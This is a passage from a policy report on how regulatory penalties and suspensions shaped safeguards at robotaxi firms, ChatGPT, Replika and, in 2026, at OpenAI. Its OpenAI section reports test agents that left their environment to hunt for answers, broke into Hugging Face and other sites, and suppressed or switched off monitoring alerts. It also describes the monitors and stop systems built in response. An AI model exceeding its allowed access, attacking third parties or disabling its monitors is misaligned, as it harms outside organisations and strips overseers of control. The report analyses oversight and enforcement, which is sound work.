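The DMV could impose this narrower sanction because it had changed its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the agency's new powers. The DMV can also restrict hours or require a person in the car. These measures resemble the fleet reduction Cruise accepted voluntarily in 2023. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how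 it has dealt with the problem.

A partial restriction leaves the company with income and a reason to repair the product. It also lowers the expected cost of reporting honestly. In the example above, if the worst likely result of an honest report were a freeway ban costing $100 million, a 10% chance of that ban would cost the company $10 million on average instead of $100 million. The public may benefit too if robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if that figure is roughly right, suspending the whole service could lead to more injuries.

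California's new rules also require every operator to have some runtime safeguards, even if it has done nothing wrong. Emergency officials can now send a message closing an area to driverless cars, and a company has two minutes after receiving it to direct its fleet to leave. The legislature called for such powers in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns. Cruise's failures may therefore have changed other companies' cars more than its own, through legislation that applied to the whole industry.

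A lab that runs its own agents could restrict them as quickly as Waymo restricts its cars. When a Waymo drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company began that same day to keep its fleet off roads at high risk of flooding, well before it had a permanent fix (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A lab could withdraw an agent's access to payments within hours and restore it after repairing the fault. Speed matters because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did. But an agent usually needs no operating permit, so an authority that wants to restrict one needs power under some other law.

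## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and Replika

In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two generative AI services to stop processing Italians' personal data: Replika, a companion chatbot, on 2 February, and ChatGPT on 30 March. These were the first orders of their kind. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy within a month, with new notices, new forms and a question about the user's age. The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but the fine led to no publicly visible change, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

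### How the Garante took ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Ten days later the Garante's president used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing data about people in Italy.

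The bug prompted the order, but the Garante had other objections too. OpenAI had not told people that it was training models on their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. It also did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum of 13.

A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a shutdown. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked access in Italy and immediately offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists all nine. Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

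### What OpenAI changed

The table sorts OpenAI's changes by whether they affected the product's behaviour, gave people a right they could use, or only produced a text.

| Change | Kind | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice about training, with a link people see before they sign up | Document | Web pages |
| "Legitimate interest" named as the legal basis for training | Document | Nothing in the product |
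| Form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | User right | Data for future models |
| Form or email for requesting correction or deletion of personal data | User right | Sometimes the model's answers |
| Date of birth for new users, age confirmation for existing ones | Product behaviour | Sign-up and login pages |
| Age check by selfie, identity document or credit card, from autumn 2023 | Product behaviour | Access in Italy |
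| Newspaper notices and an interview | Document | Nothing in the product |

None of the nine conditions concerned how OpenAI monitored its model or required ChatGPT to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult once the account was open. The age question did change the product, but it relied on whatever the user typed. The Garante's condition called for a gate that kept out everyone who gave an age under 18, whereas OpenAI blocked those under 13 and admitted older teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante still counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

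The later check was harder to get past. OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti, which told it only whether a user had passed. One option estimated age from a selfie, with an error that OpenAI put at 1.79 years. If that is the average error, many 12-year-olds could pass for 13. The other option, scanning an identity document, should be more reliable. The Garante's decision bases its description of the system mainly on OpenAI's letters and contract. It did not settle whether the new checks worked, because it assessed OpenAI's practice as of 30 March 2023, when the company had no age checks.

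Correcting false statements about people came closest to changing the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected these statements where it could, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. The Garante accepted that OpenAI had taken some steps to reduce inaccuracy after the April order, but considered the problem far from solved.

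The order had less to do with some of the other changes. OpenAI said users had been able to opt out of training by contacting support since ChatGPT's launch, and through an online form since February 2023. It also said that it had filters on inputs and outputs, block lists and software for detecting harmful content before the ban. If so, the order did not prompt the safeguards most like runtime monitoring. It mostly added information and easier ways to object, including for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI offered the new form to users across Europe, much as Google had extended its French cookie banner to other countries the year before.

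### After ChatGPT came back

OpenAI had less success with the conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return. One required it to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. By the 15 May deadline, OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, put up a web page and started work on a video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected three days later. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, but the Garante still thought the plan unlikely to reach enough people.

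The age check also took longer. OpenAI sent a list of possible methods on 31 May, the day of the deadline, and noted that European authorities had no common position on age verification. The Garante replied that OpenAI had to choose one. The company named Yoti on 29 September, one day before the system was due to be running.

One explanation is that the Garante had lost leverage. In April, every day of delay kept ChatGPT out of Italy. By May the service was back, and to apply the same pressure the Garante would have had to reimpose the ban over a media campaign. But the later tasks were also harder to do quickly. OpenAI blamed the short deadline, its small staff and a misunderstanding of the order.

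An authority that suspends an AI agent could avoid the problem by making the most important safeguard a condition for lifting the suspension. If it suspended the shop's refund agent, for example, it could require a working $100 limit before the agent handled another claim. The Garante was enforcing a privacy law, so its conditions dealt mainly with notices and rights, and OpenAI built roughly what they required.

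### Replika's age checks

Replika lets users design a "virtual friend" that can act as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the Garante ordered Replika suspended because of specific risks to children. Its San Francisco developer, Luka, said it excluded minors but had no way of checking anyone's age. According to 2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), minors could use the service freely even if they gave their age as under 18.

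In the same month, Luka stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role-play. This changed the chatbot's conversation more than anything on the ChatGPT list did. Many adult users protested, and in March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The timing is consistent with the Garante's order having prompted the restriction, but the order covered only Italy and mainly concerned children, so it does not fully explain why Luka restricted adults in other countries.

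The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, having confirmed the violations it alleged in 2023: no legal basis for processing the data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age check. Luka had added an age check by then, but after the Garante's staff examined it, Garante's *AI*, the press release about the fine, reported that the system "continues to be deficient in several respects". 2B Advice mentions the lack of a robust age gate and of an effective cooling-off procedure, which would make a child who has entered too low an age wait before trying again with an earlier year of birth.

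Replika had no age check at the time of the block, and two years later it had a poor one. An inspector who asked only whether a check existed would have missed how poor it was. The Garante ordered Luka to comply with the law and opened a separate inquiry into how it had trained its model. That inquiry covers the risk assessments and any steps to make the training data anonymous, so it may affect the product more deeply than the block did. Luka has appealed against the fine.

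### What the €15 million punished

The Garante adopted its decision against OpenAI on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban, and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue and had three parts.

| Violation | Amount |
|---|---|
| No identified legal basis for training, poor information and no age check, taken together | €9m |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5.68m |
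| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach | €0.32m |

More than a third of the total fine was for the media campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. It ordered no further changes to ChatGPT because it had already set corrective measures in April 2023.

The fine did not cover the model's false statements about people, the complaint most directly related to its behaviour. The Garante considered this violation ongoing, and OpenAI by then had an Irish subsidiary, so the Garante sent that part of the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It kept the violations it considered finished.

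### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

Under the GDPR, a company with a main or sole establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority, in the country where that establishment is. Without one, it can face every national authority at once. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante banned ChatGPT, but on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed the whole case to the Irish regulator at that point, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

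The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to the opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company sets up in the EU. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing violations, since the opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with those. But the judge took "mainly" to mean that the rule could also cover finished violations. An authority's power should not depend on first settling how long a violation lasted.

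The judgment of 18 March 2026 annulled both the fine and the new campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI never had to pay, because the court had suspended the fine a year earlier in return for a guarantee for the full amount. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the court published its reasons, notes that the Garante might still appeal.

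Lawyers disagree about what will happen to the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish regulator will take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that it probably can't, because OpenAI's conduct ended before the company had any recognised connection with Ireland. On that view, no authority can now punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT. Similarly, about a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and all their pending cases might lapse if its developer got an EU subsidiary recognised a month before the first fine.

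This matters for deterrence because setting up a subsidiary costs far less than most safeguards. In the first section's example, a firm used documents to cut its fine by 60%. OpenAI avoided the whole Italian fine because it had an Irish subsidiary. But the company told the Garante that it had been planning the office before the data breach, and the court made no finding about its motives.

### Stopping a service and fining it later

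OpenAI made changes within 29 days of the ban, but no changes have been documented in response to the fine, even though the fine was probably larger than the sales lost during the ban. OpenAI said that €15 million was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, which implies revenue of around €750,000 over four months. At that rate, four weeks offline would have cost OpenAI a few hundred thousand euros in sales.

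The ban had more effect for its size than a fine because OpenAI could end the loss by complying, while a fine for past conduct stays the same whatever the company does next. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany also opened their own investigations that spring, and a longer dispute could have led to bans in larger markets. OpenAI may have made its April 2023 changes as much to avoid those bans as to satisfy the Italian order.

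A fine can still deter companies that expect to pay it. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* cites official data showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases were presumably minor complaints, so the rate for a prominent AI company is probably higher. But no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

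Regulators have won deeper changes by delaying a product's release. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with better ways for people to object and technical safeguards that included removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output. The conditions for ChatGPT's return did not require runtime safeguards such as output filtering.

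A suspension gives a company a reason to improve its product only if the company wants to return to the market. DeepSeek remains banned in Italy after failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements. Garante (2026) describes a temporary block on Clothoff, an app run from the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Keeping such an app out of the country may be the most an authority can achieve.

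In the Rome judgment, the judge also noted that national authorities can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's regulator has the lead. The GDPR limits these measures to three months. Italy could therefore lose the power to fine an AI company but still be able to suspend its service temporarily.

### The case against the orders

OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that it had accepted the age conditions voluntarily. It had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a mass consumer service. The Garante answered that a company must follow the law before it processes people's data, not only after its product succeeds, and that the lack of a common age-check standard did not excuse having no check.

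OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company also argued the fine undermined Italy's ambitions in AI. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questions whether the fine was proportionate, since Italy had fined Clearview AI, which built a mass facial recognition database, only €5 million more. But it describes the underlying violations as difficult to dispute.

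ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the ban took a useful tool from them for four weeks over problems that notices and forms largely addressed. The Garante could have set the same conditions with a deadline and left the service running, as the CNIL did with cookie banners, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI would have moved as fast. Critics also point to the wider burden of European privacy law. PPC Land cites a claim by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, that the GDPR has raised European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with American ones. That figure covers the whole law, so it is little help in judging the burden of a short suspension.

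### Where later age checks came from

The Garante's order led directly to OpenAI's Yoti check, since the company had no age check before the order and introduced this one only in Italy. Events in the United States probably had more influence on its later worldwide system. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and other chatbot companies about risks to children, and OpenAI announced software that would estimate from people's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18. OpenAI began introducing the software in January 2026.

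Unlike the Italian system, the new one keeps assessing users after they sign up, and ChatGPT restricts what it will discuss with those the system classifies as minors. The Garante had asked OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT, whereas the lawsuit concerned what the chatbot said to a teenager who was already using it.

Italy probably had more influence on Luka's age checks, because the Garante blocked Replika over children's safety when it had no checks and was still examining them two years later. Even so, the checks Luka added did not satisfy the Garante. The regulator found similar problems at another companion service, Character.AI, which it fined €158,000 in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists weaknesses in Character.AI's age verification and protection of minors. It also lists a late risk assessment and a late appointment of an EU representative, both of which the company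 can fix without changing the chatbot.

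## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the FTC is investigating. No authority appears to have penalised OpenAI for it so far, but the company has paused training twice and says it monitors far more of what its agents do. It began making changes more than two months before any state went to court over the agents. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so a penalty would fall directly on the company that trains the models.

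### An attack during a test

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it had left out some of its public products' protections for the test. The test was very hard, and agents that could not solve it went looking for the answers. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. The model most responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

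OpenAI's fuller account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. When it later tried its monitors on the records of the attack, it concluded that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not realise what this meant. After the attack, OpenAI therefore had to extend a safeguard it already used elsewhere and make sure that somebody acted on the alerts.

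OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says its first alert came on 19 July, and that it connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and then notified Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until more than a week after they started.

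Anthropic disclosed similar incidents with its own models in the same month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also mentions disclosures by several other AI companies.

### What the authorities have done

Florida sued first, on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The suit, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was about what ChatGPT tells users. According to PPC Land (2026), it has ten counts, including negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

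In late September, probably on the 28th, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The guardrail requirement would be more like a licence than a penalty after the fact, because OpenAI would have to meet it before building its next model.

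The FTC opened its inquiry over the summer and confirmed it around 1 October. Two weeks later, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. A subpoena does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the FTC brings a case, the likely result is a consent order like Facebook's, with little or no money due for a first violation.

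On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Most of their allegations are about ChatGPT, which they say reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

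All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and the group is much smaller than the 42 that sued Meta in 2023. OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for young users and that states should make rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

### California's complaint

California's suit is the only one of these that is mainly about agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and the doctrine of public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. Authorities have traditionally used public nuisance against things that endanger a whole community, such as polluted water.

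The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Bonta says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges later attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

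According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control. OpenAI's July disclosures ranged from the break-in at Hugging Face to agents using public websites without breaking into anything, so the incidents may not all have been attacks.

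California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state alleges the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. Authorities penalised Cruise only for failing to give investigators full information, whereas California's complaint centres on the safety failure itself.

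*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that followed the attack, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. There seems to have been no ruling or settlement by early December.

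### What OpenAI says it changed

The table sets OpenAI's main steps beside the official ones.

| Date in 2026 | Official step | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues over ChatGPT | |
| 21 July | | Discloses the attack and tightens controls on research systems |
| Summer | FTC opens its inquiry | Pauses some training of its most advanced models |
| 26 August | | Announces compulsory monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training and tests |
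| 20 September to 1 October | | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
| About 28 September | Florida asks for third-party guardrails | Publishes guidelines for safety documents |
| About 1 October | FTC confirms its inquiry | |
| 14 October | Eight states sue | |
| 15 October | FTC subpoenas become public | |
| 23 October | | Announces that training has resumed without internet access |
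| 30 October | | Announces new protections for teenagers |
| 9 November | | Announces a central system for stopping agents |
| 16 November | California sues | |
| 18 November | | Publishes a summary of its safeguards |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from its score. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

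The monitoring rule is a runtime safeguard that covers the gap the attack exposed. It applies to training runs and tests in which models about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more capable, use tools. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. Whoever responds to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring requires about a fifth more computing power.

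The second pause came after the monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 or 26 September, hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. The company later dated the start of the pause to 20 September, several days before the public heard about either problem, although Condon's report gives the impression that it stopped because of the disclosures. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried the company's announcement only on 23 October.

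According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company stops agents with a central system of the same name that tracks model activity across its research computers and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output should also halt if the system itself fails. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, that an agent which got online from a training environment had run for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

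The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the agent, whereas the two and a half hours cover everything the agent did online, including the time before anyone noticed. The difference between them therefore can't be read as a 250-fold improvement. Under the August rule, an agent could still run for 30 minutes after an alert while staff worked out whether the alert was real. OpenAI has since shortened that delay for one kind of incident by having the system automatically pause the work when a research model reaches the internet.

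OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the broadest account of the safeguards, and EconoTimes summarises it in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to get past the barriers. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

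Some of the changes involve documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement could become a paperwork exercise if poor evidence has no consequences. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. If so, its evidence requirements already affect its releases.

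### What outsiders have checked

| What OpenAI reports | Outside check |
|---|---|
| How the July attack happened | The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the account |
| Why the models misbehaved | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and published their own report |
| Monitoring of all internal tool use | Apparently none |
| No live internet access in training | Apparently none |
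| Stop within 35 seconds | Apparently none |
| Protections for teenagers in ChatGPT | Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, tested an August version and found faults |

Outsiders have examined the accident much more closely than the safeguards that followed it. METR and Redwood provided a real check on OpenAI's explanation, but they published their investigation on 26 August, before Control Room or the second pause. The outside testers OpenAI mentions in November examine models and their protections against misuse. They could find a model that cheats, but in its summary OpenAI does not describe them timing a shutdown or looking for internal work that the monitors miss.

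The teen protections are in a public product, so anyone can open an account and test them, much as the CNIL's inspectors could test a cookie banner. Common Sense Media did this and reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended. Nobody outside the company can test its internal monitors this way.

There are reasons to want an outside check on OpenAI's monitors. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. About a month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, which may have led to repairs since. But they mean that a claim like "we monitor all tool use" could stop being true within a month of OpenAI announcing it.

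Outsiders sometimes find incidents that the company has not confirmed. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

### Counting violations

California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the maximum is $200,000. If the court instead counts each agent that took part in the attack, and 700 did, the maximum is $1.75 million. In connection with Florida's suit, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that ChatGPT was bringing in $2 billion a month in the spring of 2026, or about $46,000 a minute.

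California also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. A court could therefore count violations a third way, with one for each person misled, which would give a very different total. The user numbers in this table are invented.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Time for ChatGPT to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | 4 minutes |
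| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75m | 38 minutes |
| Each misled user, if there are 1 million | 1,000,000 | $2.5bn | 38 days |
| Each misled user, if there are 10 million | 10,000,000 | $25bn | 12½ months |

The last row is harder to dismiss after a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October. The jury in that case found 26 wilful lies, and a few thousand dollars for each would total far less than $25 billion. The approach that the eight states are using against OpenAI also won $942 million from Meta, equivalent to about 377,000 violations at $2,500 each. However, $2,500 is a maximum, and judges can set less. Gray's warning about the FTC's theoretical trillions applies here too.

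Whether the new monitoring pays for itself depends on how courts count violations. Suppose OpenAI spends $1 billion a year on the research computing that the monitors cover (another invented figure). A 20% overhead would then cost $200 million a year. If courts count incidents, that cost is a thousand times the largest penalty the monitoring could prevent, even if OpenAI were certain to be caught every time. If courts count 10 million misled users, lowering the chance of a penalty by one percentage point is worth $250 million, which is more than the monitoring costs.

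However, counting users makes the large penalty depend on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. The company could reduce that risk by building better monitors, but it could also promise less, which costs almost nothing and doesn't stop any agent. An authority that wants the penalty to encourage better monitors needs a law that penalises weak containment at a higher rate than $2,500 an incident.

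A penalty per incident also puts labs with better monitoring at a disadvantage, because they find more incidents. A careful lab might report 80 losses of control where a careless one would report five. At $2,500 per incident the difference hardly matters, but at $10 million the careful lab would owe $800 million and the careless one $50 million. A higher penalty would therefore need a reduction for incidents that a lab finds and reports itself, or an independent way to find the incidents that labs don't report.

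California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged practices, which could exceed any penalty calculated per incident. Those profits are hard to identify because OpenAI never sold the prototype behind most of the attack. A court could find that the tests earned nothing, or that they helped OpenAI build the products it sells.

### What a court could order

The cost of an injunction does not depend on the number of violations. If an order delayed a new model by one month, and the model would have raised revenue by 5%, OpenAI would lose $100 million, which is 500 times the maximum penalty for 80 incidents. Other states want orders that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or halt some kinds of development, and these could cost far more.

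An order can also require the safeguards themselves. The appeals court that struck down the FTC's order against LabMD objected to a general duty of reasonable security, and an order to use "adequate safeguards" might fail for the same reason. OpenAI has given California more precise wording that an order could use. A judge could require the company to stop any research agent within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, to keep live internet access out of advanced training and to monitor every internal use of tools. If OpenAI already does these things, the order would add little to its costs, but the company could no longer stop doing them when they became inconvenient.

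Someone, such as a court-appointed expert, would still have to check compliance. The expert could order a stop at a random moment and time the response, without understanding how the model works, and could stage a harmless violation to test the monitoring. Both tests require access that OpenAI has so far had no public duty to give.

There are objections to governing an AI lab by court order. A limit that makes sense in 2026 may be wrong two years later, and a judge has less technical help than an agency such as NHTSA. OpenAI also objects, with some reason, that the suit singles it out. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or any other lab whose agents behave in similar ways. OpenAI could pay for safeguards that its competitors skip, unless legislation or the White House accord signed in September leads them to adopt the same ones.

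### Why OpenAI acted

The accident is the best-supported explanation for the first changes. OpenAI tightened its research systems on the day it disclosed the attack, and in August it extended monitoring to the kind of test that had lacked it. The second pause also followed an incident that the company's own monitors had found. OpenAI's engineers had learned something specific about what could go wrong and would have had reason to fix it even if no law applied.

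OpenAI might have added some of the safeguards even without the accident. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, which calls for stronger protections at that level. The August rules are also stricter for more capable models. They require monitoring in training and testing for models about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but cover every use of tools for Astra-class models. The accident alone does not explain that extra requirement.

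Pressure from others in the industry probably affected what OpenAI disclosed. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised that day to publish a technical report. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences, which is 500 times the penalty for 80 incidents. OpenAI announced the METR and Redwood investigation on 29 July. This order of events is consistent with outside pressure, though OpenAI may already have been planning both reports.

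Labs can also disclose incidents for publicity, since a report that a lab's agents can break into other companies advertises how capable the agents are. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first". This motive gives no reason to doubt that the monitors exist, since a lab gains little publicity from spending a fifth more on computing.

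Political pressure is harder to separate from the accident, because legislators were reacting to the same events. In September members of Congress were pushing for "kill switches" for AI, and in November OpenAI announced Control Room, which is roughly a kill switch. Six weeks is a short time to build such a system from nothing, so the company had probably started earlier. The White House applied less pressure. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", which made a federal crackdown look unlikely during OpenAI's second pause.

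There is little evidence that customers or investors prompted the new safeguards. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data or products, and most of the safeguards protect research systems that customers never see. Investors may have demanded changes in private, but they would have heard about the attack when everyone else did, so the timing of the safeguards cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to investors or to the attack itself.

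The suits of October and November cannot have caused changes that OpenAI made between July and September. OpenAI could still have acted in July because it expected to be sued, but its legal position was unclear at first. Hutchins pointed out that hacking law generally applies only to someone who knowingly hacks a website, and OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack anyone. By late summer the FTC had begun its inquiry, and California sent subpoenas at some point before it sued. Nobody outside the company can tell how much its lawyers influenced its engineers once these investigations began.

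Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it disclosed similar incidents in the same month and the FTC is investigating it too, but in August it saw no need to pause training. If the federal inquiry had been the main reason for OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic would have had a similar reason to stop. The attack by OpenAI's agents was more prominent and may have been more serious, so the accident explains the difference better than the FTC inquiry does.

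Some of OpenAI's later announcements came closer in time to legal action. It published its guidelines for safety documents at about the time of Florida's request, new teen protections 16 days after the eight states sued, and the summary of its safeguards two days after California sued. Two of these three are documents, whereas both pauses and the August monitoring rule followed incidents. OpenAI may therefore tend to respond to lawsuits by publishing documents and change its systems only after accidents. The timing may also be coincidental, because OpenAI announced so much that autumn that some announcement was bound to fall near each lawsuit, and it could hardly have written the safeguards summary, a long paper, in two days.

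Penalties may have more effect on whether the safeguards last. Alarm over the attack will fade, but the monitoring will still require a fifth more computing power, and competitors without it will be able to train more for the same money. If OpenAI's managers are tempted to cut back on monitoring in 2028, an injunction would give its safety staff a reason to refuse, as the FTC's order did for Twitter's security employees in 2022.

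## What studies of many firms show

The enforcement cases involving Facebook, Tesla and OpenAI are famous because the harm or the penalty was unusually large, so they may not show how an ordinary penalty affects an ordinary firm. To find out, researchers have followed hundreds or thousands of firms at once, though not yet firms that deploy AI agents. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where regulators chose some firms at random for inspection and injuries then fell by 3% to 10%. The evidence on data protection is weaker because most researchers have counted trackers, buttons or words in privacy policies, and few have measured harm.

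### The trouble with famous cases

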